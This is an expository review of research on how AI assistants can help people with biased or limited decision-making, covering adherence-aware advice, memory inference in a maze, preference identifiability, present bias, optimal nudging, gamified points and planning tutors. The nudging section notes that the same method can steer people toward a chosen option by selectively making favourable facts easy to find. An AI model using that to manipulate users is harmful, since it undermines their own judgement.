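In practice, people ignore much of the advice they get. In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a decision tool 71% of the time, and these overrides reduced profitability by almost 6%. They model such a user as following the advice at each step with probability θ, the adherence level, and otherwise doing what they would have done anyway.

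Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that following good advice half the time can be worse than having no advice. Their example can be thought of as a doctor's choice between two treatments. The familiar treatment leads to a good outcome. The new one leads to the same outcome with a small extra benefit if the doctor also follows the advice at the next step, but to a bad outcome if the doctor falls back on old habits there.

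With a discount factor of 0.5, the familiar treatment is worth 0.5 and the new one, followed throughout, 0.55. For a doctor who follows the advice with probability θ at each step, the expected value is

0.5 + θ(θ − 0.95)

This is 0.455 at θ = 0.9. At θ = 0.5 it is 0.275, little more than half of what the doctor would have achieved without advice. The advice helps only a doctor who complies more than 95% of the time. Unless compliance is perfect, the possible loss grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1. Like the sacrifice in chess, the new treatment is excellent advice only for someone who will also get the next step right.

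The assistant should plan for the probability θ that the user will follow its advice. In every state, it weights the consequences of its advice by θ and those of the user's habit by 1 − θ, then picks the advice with the best combined result. This is an ordinary MDP with altered probabilities and rewards, so it is easy to solve. The best advice changes in jumps as θ falls, and when θ is low enough, the best advice is to keep to the habit. Advice chosen this way never does worse on average than the user's habit. If the assistant knows θ only roughly, it should plan for the lowest plausible value.

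How much this matters depends on what users do when they don't follow the advice. In a simulation of machine maintenance, advice that assumed full compliance lost up to 13.3% of the achievable value when the operator's habit was never to repair anything. In a simplified medical example, the loss was up to 6.5% when the habit was to give a low dose, less than 1% for a medium dose and almost nothing for a high dose. Adapting advice to likely noncompliance also helped in a study of Alibaba's warehouses cited by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet. Changing the recommended box size for orders on which workers were likely to overrule the system reduced overruling by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

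Assuming a single θ for all advice is crude, because people are more likely to reject a strange suggestion than a familiar one. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (2023) models compliance as depending on both the situation and the suggestion. It also lets the assistant stay silent, so that it gives advice only when the decision is critical.

Advice can also leave users who trust it worse off, because it affects what else they do before deciding. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) analyses people who can gather more information after hearing from an AI. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of being ill. A correct decision is worth 1 to the doctor, and a perfect test takes effort equivalent to 0.25. Without advice, the doctor orders the test and is always right. If an AI that is right 80% of the time gives its opinion first, following it is worth 0.8, while testing is worth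 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The doctor therefore skips the test and is wrong one time in five. The saved effort leaves the doctor slightly better off, but the patient gets worse decisions.

### Tips learned from other people's mistakes

An assistant can give the user one rule to remember instead of advising on each action. *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021) describes a method for finding such rules in records of what people did. Each possible rule has the form "if this condition holds, take that action". For each one, the program replaces people's recorded actions with the rule's action wherever the rule applies, and adds up how much better the results would have been, assuming ideal play afterwards. It keeps the rule with the highest total.

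They tested it in a game where players run a virtual kitchen, assigning chopping, cooking and plating to a chef, a sous-chef and a server. In the harder version, played by 1,011 people, the chef leaves after two rounds and players have four more to adapt. At best, making four burgers then takes 34 time steps.

The program's tip for the harder version was to have the server cook twice. Players disliked it because they had just learned that the server cooks slowly. Earlier players, asked to choose the most useful tip for others, had favoured having the server cook once, which was a step in the right direction but did not go far enough. A third group got a tip that merely copied a frequent action of the ideal strategy, and a fourth got no tip.

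In the last round, players with the program's tip averaged 37.1 steps, and 19% of them reached the best possible result, compared with less than 1% in each of the other groups. The tip that copied a frequent action made players slower than no tip, probably because it concerned the end of the game, when little could be improved. In the easier version, which had 1,317 players and kept the chef throughout, the program's tip raised the share of perfect games to 35%, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups.

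More players followed the human tip than the program's, but the share following the program's more than doubled over the four rounds. Some wrote that they had ignored the program's tip until they got into trouble. They also picked up other parts of the ideal strategy that no tip had mentioned, so the tip worked partly as a boost. But it stayed available in every round, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would have remembered without it.

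Narayanan and colleagues object that this method values each tip as if the user would play perfectly afterwards. This matters because people may not be able to use the tip they are given. One player in the kitchen game called the tip bad because they "couldn't figure out how to incorporate it successfully". A tip chosen with the human value function might have been less ambitious and helped more people a little, but perhaps fewer of them would have found the best strategy.

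### Narrowing the choice instead of making it

An assistant can avoid the problem of ignored advice by removing the worst options and leaving the rest to the user. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, use an AI that scores every available action from 0 to 1. The user may choose any action whose score is within a margin ε of the best. If four actions score 1, 0.95, 0.7 and 0, a margin of 0.1 leaves two of them. A margin of 0 leaves only the AI's favourite, and a margin of 1 leaves everything. (The system also adds a little randomness to the scores, so that the user's results change smoothly as ε changes.)

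Because of this smoothness, a search can find a good margin without testing every value. It tests the middle of each half of the range from 0 to 1, discards intervals whose results are clearly too poor, splits the remaining ones and repeats the process.

In the experiment, 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds of a game in which a wildfire spreads across a map and the player can put out one burning square at a time. With a margin of around 0.1, players did 29.65% better than people without help. They also did 2.31% better than the AI alone, although the AI was much better than unaided players. This second difference is small but statistically significant, so people contributed something even after the AI had removed most of their options.

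The scores come from the AI, so they don't allow for a particular user's later mistakes. Choosing the margin based on how well real people did with each option partly makes up for this. But Straitouri and colleagues used the same margin for every situation and player, and they tested it only in this game. A margin that varies with the situation might work better.

The players also could not overrule the system, because they could not select the squares it had excluded. This does little harm in a game, but a doctor who knows something about a patient that the AI doesn't may need an option it has removed. Straitouri and colleagues say that high-stakes uses would have to consider safety and fairness as well as average results.

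## A forgetful user: inferring the impairment, then choosing a reminder or direct advice

If someone makes a bad choice because they have forgotten something, a reminder may be enough, and it would leave the decision with them. To choose between a reminder and direct advice, an assistant has to know how forgetful the user is. *More Than Irrational*, by Zhu, Katt and Kaski, describes an assistant that works this out by watching a simulated user move through a maze.

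### A maze that tests memory

The maze is T-shaped. The user starts in the hallway, and a room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball. The two arms at the top end at different objects, and the user has to reach the one that matches the object in the room. The user earns 1 point for finishing at the correct object, minus up to 0.9 for the time taken, and nothing for finishing at the wrong one. Users see only the squares around them, so they must look into the bottom room first and remember the object there.

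At every step, the user loses each stored sighting of the object with probability θ, the decay rate. A sighting therefore survives n steps with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. With θ = 0.4, that is 60% after one step and 22% after three. A user who starts with three sightings has a 52% chance of still having at least one of them after three steps.

Zhu and his co-authors used reinforcement learning to find the best way to act at each decay rate, so their users plan well but rely on a faulty memory.

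| Decay rate | What the user does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Takes one step down, sees the object and goes straight to the matching end |
| 0.4 | Collects several sightings of the object before leaving |
| 0.7 | Leaves, forgets the object and goes back to check |
| 1 | Skips the room and guesses |

Going back is sensible for a user who has forgotten the ball, though it looks irrational to an observer who remembers it. Guessing is also sensible if looking would take time and the user would not remember what they saw. Like the sophisticated users in earlier sections, these users plan around their own weakness. The model does not include people who overestimate their memory, who would leave the room too soon.

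### Estimating the decay rate from moves

The assistant sees the maze, everything the user sees and every move the user makes. It doesn't see what the user still remembers, so it has to estimate both the decay rate and the current state of the user's memory. The number of possible memories grows too fast for an exact calculation, so the assistant uses a nested particle filter, which keeps a sample of guesses on two levels. The outer guesses are decay rates, and each has its own set of inner guesses about what a user with that decay rate might now remember.

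After each move, the assistant updates the guesses in four steps:

1. It lets every simulated memory fade at the decay rate it belongs to.
2. It works out what a user with that memory would believe about the goal.
3. It calculates how likely such a user would be to make the move it has just observed.
4. It gives more weight to the memories and decay rates that made this move likely, and less to the others.

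Suppose that the assistant considers only two forgetting rates per step, 0.1 and 0.7, and starts with equal weights. The user saw the ball three steps ago and now turns back. Suppose also that users who remember the ball turn back 5% of the time, and users who have forgotten it 80%. At a rate of 0.1, 27% of the simulated memories no longer include the ball, so the probability of turning back is 25%. At a rate of 0.7, 97% no longer include it, and the probability is 78%. Seeing the user turn back therefore raises the weight of the higher rate from 50% to 75% and puts the probability that the user has forgotten the ball at 96%.

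In the simulations, the average error after 100 steps was 0.0087, on a scale from 0 to 1. The error had fallen by 90% from its first-step level after 45 steps, and by 95% after 78. Most of the improvement came within two or three runs through the maze. For one user with a true rate of 0.4, the estimate hovered between 0.4 and 0.6 for a while, because users with different rates often make the same moves.

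The final error is tiny partly because of the set-up. The true rate was always one of eleven values (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1), and the assistant chose among the same eleven. An error far below 0.1 means it nearly always settled on exactly the right one. Real people's rates would fall between these values, or their memories would follow a different rule.

### When a reminder is not enough

The assistant can stay silent, remind the user of something they saw earlier, or suggest the next move. A reminder carries a small penalty and a suggestion a larger one. The assistant's reward is the user's score minus these penalties, and it learned the following policy:

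| Decay rate | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 | Rarely intervenes |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | Gives memory hints and some action hints |
| 0.9 and above | Mainly suggests the move directly |

The assistant also learned when to intervene. In the runs that *More Than Irrational* shows in detail, it reminded moderately forgetful users near the end of the maze, just before they had to choose an arm. It gave the user with a decay rate of 1 a single suggestion, on the last step.

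A reminder restores the sighting for the current move, but the user forgets it again before the next one with probability θ. If the user needs the information for three moves, one reminder lasts long enough 36% of the time when θ is 0.4, but only 1% of the time when θ is 0.9. The assistant could repeat the reminder at every move, but would incur the penalty each time. The user can act on a suggestion to turn left immediately, so they don't have to remember it.

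The simulated users always believe a reminder, but they follow a suggestion only when they are unsure what to do. That rule suits this kind of forgetting, which leaves users unsure because the memory is missing. A user who confidently misremembered the ball would ignore the suggestion. The policy also depends on the penalties, which represent the user's mental effort and the computing involved, but not the independence users lose when someone else tells them where to go.

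### One behaviour, many explanations

Zhu and his co-authors tested the assistant only on users simulated from the model it assumed. It had the correct map, goal and rule of forgetting, and had to infer only the decay rate and the contents of the user's memory. A real person might go back to the room because they are anxious, didn't look properly the first time, or like the ball. The assistant would attribute all of these to forgetting because its model includes no other explanation.

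Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how deep this problem goes. They treat behaviour as the product of two unknowns: what a person wants, and how the person turns wants into actions, including every bias. Two people could then take exactly the same path through the maze:

- One wants to reach the matching end and always makes the best move for getting there.
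- The other wants to reach the wrong end and always makes the worst move for getting there.

More observation can't distinguish the two explanations, because they predict the same behaviour in every possible situation. But an assistant that adopted the second would steer the user toward the wrong goal. In general, behaviour alone doesn't rule out any goal, because for any goal one can imagine a way of planning that ignores it and still produces the observed behaviour.

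Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve this problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann find that some of the simplest explanations are absurd. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. One absurd explanation is that the person wants nothing and just behaves that way. Another is that the person always wants to do exactly what they are doing, so they never make a mistake and an assistant has nothing to correct. The reversed explanation in the example above is also about as simple as the sensible one.

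These results hold for any reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are more complicated than the absurd ones, because a realistic account of human bias needs so much detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for a product, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

They conclude that anyone who infers goals from behaviour needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, and often make the same ones.

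### Assuming part of the answer

Evans and colleagues' program, which attributed visits to a doughnut shop to temptation, considers a limited set of possible faults: a person may have false beliefs, may discount hyperbolically, and may or may not foresee their own discounting. It weighs all the combinations. Someone who takes a detour to a vegetarian café may be avoiding the doughnut shop, or may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. People who saw the same route offered both explanations.

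This shows that the program reasons somewhat like a human observer, but human observers may be wrong too. Evans and colleagues showed 50 people the three trips from which the program had inferred a preference for the café, and 54% agreed with the inference. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so people were close to evenly split.

An assistant can be right about a person's bias and still be unable to tell what the person wants. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) describe someone who buys a gym membership and then goes home without exercising. This person is naive about their own bias and gives a reward a weight of 1 if it comes now, 1/2 if it comes one step later and 1/3 if it comes two steps later. The first column below has Skalse and Abate's numbers, and the second describes another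 person who would behave the same way.

| | Wants to be fit | Likes being a member |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Enjoying the benefits | 30 | 0 |
| How buying looks at the start | −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 | 1 |
| How exercising looks after buying | −16 + 15 = −1 | −1 |
| Best plan without discounting | Buy and exercise | Buy and go home |

Reminding the first person of the benefits might help them do something they want to do, but it would only annoy the second. Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity arises in nearly every environment of the type they study, even when the observer has unlimited data and knows exactly how the person discounts.

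### Asking the user

An assistant could ask these two people whether they want to get fit. In the maze, it could ask what the user saw in the room, to learn whether the user forgot or likes the ball. The answers would add information that the moves don't contain.

But Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people's views of themselves can't settle the matter. People's answers about their own values change with details as small as the order of the questions, and people have blind spots about their own biases. In an experiment they cite, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side. So an assistant that trusts what users say also makes a normative assumption, though probably one most users would want it to make. Whether it may then act against a user's present wishes is a separate question.

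### Learning the bias where the goal is known

The maze assistant avoids the impossibility result because it already knows which end the user wants to reach. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) generalize this approach in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They train a neural network on tasks where the person's goal is known, so that it learns how this person plans, and then use it to infer the person's goals in other tasks.

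They tested this on simulated people moving around grids with seven rewarding or unpleasant squares. The people were present-biased, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or unbiased, with and without random errors. The network learned from 7,000 tasks with known goals, then inferred the goals in 1,000 others. The score is the share of the possible reward that a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred goals.

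| How the system allowed for the person's planning | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed that people always choose the best action | 67.0% |
| Assumed that people choose better actions more often | 79.7% |
| Learned it from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| Learned it without known goals, starting from near-perfect planning | 86.4% |
| Learned it without known goals or any starting assumption | 2.6% |

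Consistent with the impossibility result, the system learned almost nothing about what people wanted when it made no assumption about how they plan (last row). The vague assumption that people are fairly good at getting what they want was enough for it to learn most of what they wanted (fourth row).

Shah and colleagues are nevertheless cautious about their method, because its neural network only approximates planning. When they replaced the network with an exact planning calculation, the score for an unbiased person rose from 86.9% to 98.1%. They conclude that the accuracy lost by approximating outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. Their detailed results support this for people who make no random errors. But for naive, present-biased people who also make random errors, the learned planner scored 98.5%, while the exact calculation, which accounted for neither the bias nor the errors,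 scored only 47.7%. Real people make random errors, so the method may be more useful than its inventors suggest, although the experiment tested it only on simulated people.

A person's mistakes can even make their goal easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a hole who could go for either of two rewards. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so the move doesn't show which one they want. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the preferred reward, which shows their preference.

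Difficult decisions can also reveal more than easy ones. Suppose that a doctor treats patients whenever the chance of illness is above 20%. This implies that the doctor considers missing an illness four times as bad as treating a healthy person. Only doubtful cases can reveal the 20% threshold, since any doctor would treat a patient who is certainly ill. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) gives conditions under which an observer can work out such a trade-off exactly, even if the person decides imperfectly.

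All of this requires the bias to stay the same across tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption and expect people to have different biases in different tasks. If a therapy app measured forgetfulness with a memory game, the results might reveal little about why a patient forgets to exercise.

### How strong is present bias?

Researchers have measured present bias more often than most impairments, and the results depend on what people are waiting for. Cheung, Tymula and Wang combined 86 studies in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*. For money, they estimate an average β of 0.938 (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972), which means delayed money loses only about 6% of its weight on top of ordinary discounting. For other rewards, the average is 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857). Present bias for effort, where participants do actual work, is stronger than for money but weaker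 than for rewards such as consumption.

Most of the worked examples of procrastination above used a β of 0.5, a much stronger bias than these averages. On the kind of task Akagi and Kurashima studied, a person with a β of 0.75 would never quit midway. But individuals differ a lot from the averages, and an assistant will mostly deal with people who have trouble reaching their goals.

The figure for money has also changed; Wang and colleagues put it at 0.87 in a 2021 draft. Both figures are corrected for selective reporting, the preference for publishing positive results. In *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021) looked at 220 estimates from experiments in which people divide a budget between earlier and later dates. They also found present bias on average, but the results varied widely between studies. The type of reward explained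 more of this variation than anything else, though less clearly after they corrected for selective reporting.

The same person can also be more present-biased about one thing than another. In *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards* (2020), Cheung, Tymula and Wang tested 697 Chinese high school students from low-income families. They found strong present bias for both money and food, but a student's bias for one was only moderately correlated with their bias for the other. The money measurements predicted the students' behaviour outside the experiment better than the food measurements did. A questionnaire about money may therefore be a reasonable starting point for an app, but it can't replace observing the user's behaviour in the task itself.

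### Why β is hard to separate from δ

One user's β is harder to estimate than the average β across users. Suppose a reward tomorrow counts 60% as much to the user as a reward today. The user might have a β of 0.6 and a δ of 1, or a β of 1 and a δ of 0.6. A deadline could help only in the first case. Choices between today and tomorrow depend only on the product βδ, so they don't show which case applies.

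Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, find the same difficulty in longer sequences of choices. Their method can estimate the product βδ precisely, but not β or δ separately, even though they simplify the problem by assuming that people foresee their own bias.

They also prove a result much like Armstrong and Mindermann's: for any values of β and δ, some set of preferences will reproduce the observed choices exactly. To narrow down the values, a researcher needs something that changes the later consequences of a choice without changing how the choice feels now. Abbring and colleagues think that looking for people who willingly restrict their own future options may be more promising. An app could offer users a binding deadline and record who accepts. Someone who accepts probably has a present bias and knows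 it, but a refusal would show little, because users who are unaware of their bias see no need for a deadline.

### Foresight that changes with the situation

An impairment may change even within a single task. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* infers how many steps ahead people plan and lets this number vary with the situation. The data come from 52 people crossing simulated roads and 47 people driving on a simulated highway.

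| Model | Actions predicted correctly, crossing | Actions predicted correctly, driving |
|---|---|---|
| Plans all the way to the end | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Foresight fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Foresight varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copies people's actions without inferring goals | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting foresight vary improves the predictions, but the model that only copies people predicts even better. Accurate prediction is therefore weak evidence that a model has found the right goal or impairment.

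The links between inferred foresight and personality were also weak. More anxious people varied their foresight less when crossing roads, but the correlation was only −0.30, and it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for task performance. Near other vehicles, people tended to plan fewer steps ahead when crossing and more when driving. In both tasks, people who described themselves as more impulsive tended to shift more, but the link was statistically significant only for driving. The estimated shift for driving also varied considerably between training runs of the model. An assistant that measured someone's foresight at a crossing and relied on it on the highway could predict that they would plan less far ahead in traffic when they were in fact planning further.

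## People who plan too few steps ahead: cheaper information, points or training

An assistant can help a user who looks only a step ahead by making it easier to look further, by building later consequences into a score the user sees now, or by training the user to look in the right places. Researchers have tried all three methods on similar planning games, so they are easier to compare than most interventions.

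### Making the right look cheaper

Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2020), in *Optimal nudging*, treat deciding as a series of looks at the problem, each of which takes effort. The person stops when another look no longer seems worth the effort.

Suppose a savings account is sure to earn 50, and a fund will earn either 20 or 70. The user thinks the fund's two returns are equally likely, but can find the actual one in the small print. A user who doesn't read it expects 45 from the fund and picks the account. A user who reads it picks the fund half the time and earns 60 on average, so reading is worth 10. If the effort of reading is as bad for the user as losing 12, skipping it is sensible. If the assistant cuts that effort to 6, for example by moving the figure to the top of the page, the user reads it.

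An assistant that already knows the figure can be more selective about when to nudge. Making the figure easier to find raises the user's result from 50 to 64 if the fund will earn 70, but lowers it to 44 if the fund will earn 20, because the user then spends effort reading it without benefit. The best nudge therefore depends on facts that the assistant knows and the user doesn't.

Callaway and colleagues describe this with a metalevel MDP, which is an MDP about thinking. Its states are the person's beliefs, and its actions are the possible looks, plus stopping to choose. Each look has a negative reward, which is its effort. Stopping brings the value of whatever the person then picks. Finding the best nudge takes four steps:

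1. Write the decision as a metalevel MDP.
2. Define the possible nudges. Here they are reductions in the effort of particular looks, up to a fixed total.
3. Decide what to maximise. Callaway and colleagues chose the value of the final choice minus the effort of getting there.
4. Simulate what the person would do under different reductions and keep the best set.

Working out the ideal order of looks is slow, so the simulated person judges each look as if they had to choose right after it. The goal in step 3 can be anything, including making people pick a particular option. In that case, the program will make the facts that favour that option easy to look up and leave the others hard to look up.

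Callaway and colleagues tested the method on 150 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each round, participants chose one of six gambles, and the colour of a ball decided which of its three payoffs they got. Uncovering a hidden payoff took up to four clicks, at 1 point per click. Uncovering everything would have taken 36 points on average, and the program could reduce that total by 6. In half of the rounds it calculated where to apply these reductions, and in the other half it applied them at random.

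| Average points per round | Random reductions | Calculated reductions |
|---|---|---|
| Payout of the chosen gamble | 85.54 | 93.14 |
| Spent on clicks | 3.99 | 3.48 |
| Left over | 81.55 | 89.66 |

A gamble picked blindly would return about 75, so the calculated reductions more than doubled what people gained by looking. People chose better and spent less on looking.

People in the game had to click to see a payoff, so the researchers didn't have to guess what they were thinking about. The researchers also hid the reductions in clicks by randomly varying how many each payoff required. Knowing what people are considering and hiding a nudge would both be harder outside the game. Callaway and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can guess a nudge's purpose may also respond to that purpose. In the savings example, a user who knows that the assistant highlights only good news can pick the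 fund without reading what it highlights.

### How much does the calculation add?

The same three researchers then applied the model to familiar nudges in *Optimal nudging for cognitively bounded agents* (2023). Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) describe that paper's experiments and re-analyse the results in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*. Participants chose one of several baskets, which held different numbers of prizes, and some kinds of prize were worth more than others. They paid to uncover how many of each kind a basket held.

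In one version, with five baskets and five kinds of prize, six of the numbers were visible from the start. Picking a basket blindly would earn 150 points. After subtracting the points they spent to reveal more numbers, people earned 162.7 points when the six numbers were random, 169.8 when three of them were the most extreme in the table, and 174.5 when the program chose those three. The simple rule of showing extreme numbers needs no model of the user, and it achieved about 60% of the program's improvement over random numbers.

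A plain default also did well in another version, where the program offered the basket with the most prizes overall, ignoring what each kind of prize was worth. This raised average earnings from 160.9 to 174.9 points and the share of people who ended up with that basket from 51% to 88%. The default worked because it was usually a good choice. But people accepted it outright about as often whether or not another basket was better, so it did little to help them notice when they should choose differently.

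Handing the decision to an AI agent doesn't remove the influence of a default. Cherep and colleagues found that GPT-4o and several other models from 2024 and early 2025 chose the default almost every time. Newer models may behave differently.

### Points that stand in for the future

Cheaper information still leaves users to work out what it means for them. Points can do that part of the planning too. Lieder, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Gamification of Behavior Change*, describe the aim as making the action that is best in the long run the most appealing one in the short run. The points for a step equal the value of the state it leads to minus the value of the present state:

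points = γ · V(next state) − V(present state)

Suppose a user can start a project that feels like −10 now and brings 50 later, or enjoy something worth 5 now with nothing afterwards. V is the value of a state if the user chooses well from there on, and the discount factor γ is 1. V is 40 at the start, because the best plan brings −10 + 50. V is 50 when the project is half finished and 0 at both endings.

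| Step | Real reward | Points | Score on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the project | −10 | 50 − 40 = 10 | 0 |
| Take the pleasure | 5 | 0 − 40 = −40 | −35 |
| Finish the project | 50 | 0 − 50 = −50 | 0 |

A user who looks only at the next reward would take the 5. With the points added, the same user compares scores of 0 and −35 and starts the project. The best step scores 0, and any other step scores minus the amount the user would lose by taking it.

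Points of this kind leave the best plan unchanged, because over a whole route they add up to the value of the last state minus the value of the first. That total is −40 on every route, so the project is still 35 ahead. Users can't collect points by doing and undoing the same task, because the points for returning to an earlier state add up to zero. A cruder scheme, such as 10 points for every task ticked off, would reward people for inventing tasks.

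This guarantee most helps users who plan to the end, and they need it least. They will still find the best plan if the assistant gets the value of an intermediate state wrong, because the error cancels out later. A one-step planner doesn't look far enough ahead for the error to cancel. If the assistant valued the half-finished project at 10 instead of 50, starting it would score −40, and this user would choose the pleasure, which scores −35.

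### From flight plans to a to-do list

In the first test of such bonus points, 186 people planned flights around six cities, where the most profitable route included flights that lost money. People without help lost a median of 18.75 points per round, while those who saw the bonus points included in the prices on the map gained 5. Bonus points based on rough estimates of the values helped less. A simpler bonus, which rewarded flying towards the most lucrative city and did not follow the formula, made no significant difference.

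The effect of the points also depends on how an app displays them. In a second experiment, with 316 people, showing the points next to the real payoffs had no significant effect, but showing one score that combined the two had a significant effect. Many people were apparently unwilling or unable to add two numbers for every option.

Another experiment gave people a to-do list app with five daunting writing tasks and offered $20 for finishing all of them by a distant deadline. When the app gave each task points for its contribution to the $20, 85% of people finished, compared with 56% of those who saw equal points or none. Nearly all the difference was in whether people completed the first task. About 95% of those who completed one task went on to complete all five, with or without the calculated points.

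A final experiment added five equally hard tasks that together paid only $1. Among people with calculated points, 11% spent time on them, compared with 33% of those without points and 42% of those whose points depended only on a task's length. Points based on length, which would be a natural choice for an app, gave people no reason to prefer the $20 project. However, the calculated points did not significantly increase the share of people who finished that project.

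In all of these tests the researchers had set the rewards themselves, so the program had the correct value for each goal. A real to-do list doesn't include these values. Someone has to estimate how much a finished tax return is worth compared with a phone call to a friend, and the points will be only as accurate as that estimate.

### A field test with a drinking habit

Lieder and colleagues applied the idea outside the laboratory with a chatbot that helps people form the habit of drinking water at a fixed moment, such as the first bite of lunch. The program represents the strength of the habit as a number s between 0 and 1. Drinking closes a tenth of the gap between s and 1, and missing a day reduces s by a tenth. The program treats the effort of drinking as 1 − s, so it falls as the habit grows.

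In this model, drinking today brings the user closer to the goal by as much as the effort it takes, so the value of drinking is also 1 − s. The chatbot multiplies this value by 13 and rounds it. Someone who drank on two of the past seven days starts at s = 2/7, and on the first day gets 9 points for drinking or loses 4 for not drinking. As the habit grows, the reward for drinking shrinks and the penalty for missing a day tends to rise.

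The study ran for 40 days with 132 people, who used the chatbot for the first 21 days. People who earned points reported drinking as planned on an average of 14.7 of those 21 days. People who got reminders and praise without points averaged 11.6 days, as did people who only answered a daily question. Over the following two weeks, the groups no longer differed significantly. All three were drinking as planned on about five days a week, up from about two before the study.

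The points therefore worked while people were receiving them, but the study detected no lasting advantage. Fewer than 30 people per group provided complete data, so it could easily have missed a moderate one. Three weeks also seems too short under the model, where a habit is established at s = 0.9 and someone starting at 2/7 would need 19 successful days in a row to get there.

Nobody in the study received a fixed number of points per day, so the results don't show whether the calculation mattered. Lieder and colleagues call a comparison with simpler point schemes a crucial next step.

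### Training people to look at the end first

A training program can try to change how people plan, so that they don't need highlighted facts or points. In *A cognitive tutor for helping people overcome present bias*, Lieder, Callaway and colleagues built one around a game in which a spider takes three steps through a web and gains or loses money at each stop. The amounts are hidden, and uncovering one costs $1 of game money. The first stop is worth between −4 and 4, the second between −8 and 8, and the last between −48 and 48.

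The best strategy is to look at the possible last stops first and quit looking as soon as one shows 48. In the first round, 38% of the control group looked only at the first stops. That counts here as planning too few steps ahead. Lieder and colleagues call it present bias, but nobody had to wait long for a reward.

The tutor judges each look instead of each move. It calculates Q(b, c), the value of taking look c when the player has beliefs b, and compares the player's click with the best one available:

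loss = max Q(b, c′) − Q(b, c)

This is the same kind of number as the 35 in the points example, but it applies to a step in thinking. After a poor click, the program highlights a better one and makes the player wait, for longer if the loss is larger.

Lieder and colleagues ran four experiments, with about 50 people in each group. In the last three experiments, the test was a harder game with five steps and a different story. The scores are average earnings per round, in game money.

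| Test | With the tutor | Comparison groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same game, straight afterwards | 36.2 | 24.6 after practice alone |
| Harder game, straight afterwards | 37.4 | 27.4 after practice alone |
| Harder game, 24 hours later | 39.9 | 39.1 after practice alone |
| Harder game, 24 hours later, after reading about the strategy | 38.0 | 24.2 after reading only; 38.8 after reading and watching a video |

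The averages in the third row are too close together to fit the highly significant difference that Lieder and colleagues report, so one of the averages is probably a misprint. A later study found a clear difference in a very similar test.

The last row shows that reading about the strategy was not enough, but watching a video demonstration worked as well as using the tutor. In this game at least, people needed to see the strategy in use, and personal feedback on every click added no measurable benefit.

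### How far the skill carries

The later study, *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* (Callaway, Jain and colleagues, 2022), added a group that received feedback on its moves, such as "You should have gone left". On the study's scale, 0 is a random choice and 100 is approximately the best possible result.

| Test | Feedback on looks | Feedback on moves | Practice alone |
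|---|---|---|---|
| Same game | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Harder game | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Harder game, 24 hours later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Planning a road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

In the first three tests, being told the right move was no better than practising without any feedback. Knowing the move solves one problem but, unlike being shown where to look, doesn't teach people how to approach the next. The tutor's hints also seem to need the waiting times to work. In a separate experiment, neither had a significant effect alone, but together they did.

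The road trip tested whether people would use the strategy in a different setting. Players looked up hotel prices by typing in the names of cities, and the trip had to end in a city with an airport, where prices varied most. Almost everyone trained by the tutor had learned to look at the end first in the spider game, but they did so in only 46% of their road trips. People who had received feedback on their moves and people who had only practised each did so in 39%. The tutor group scored significantly higher than the practice group, but not significantly higher than the feedback group.

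Callaway and colleagues expect even less transfer in everyday life. Their participants planned the road trips right after the training, once they had answered questions about where else its lesson might apply.

The opposite problem occurred in a follow-up experiment, where people kept using the strategy in a game in which it had no particular advantage. Someone who has learned to start planning from the end may do so even when the next step matters more. Callaway and colleagues want to solve this problem before anyone uses such tutors outside the laboratory. They also suggest avoiding the transfer problem by training people on the real task, for example with an app that responds when users drift from their chosen work.

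### What remains when the assistant stops

| | Cheaper information | Points | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assistant must know | The hidden facts of this decision | The value of every state the user might reach | What decisions of this kind have in common |
| What it must observe | Nothing during the decision, if its model of the user is right | Which steps the user has taken | Where the user looks |
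| Evidence of a lasting effect | None in these experiments | No significant difference after the field test | Clear after 24 hours, weaker in a different task |

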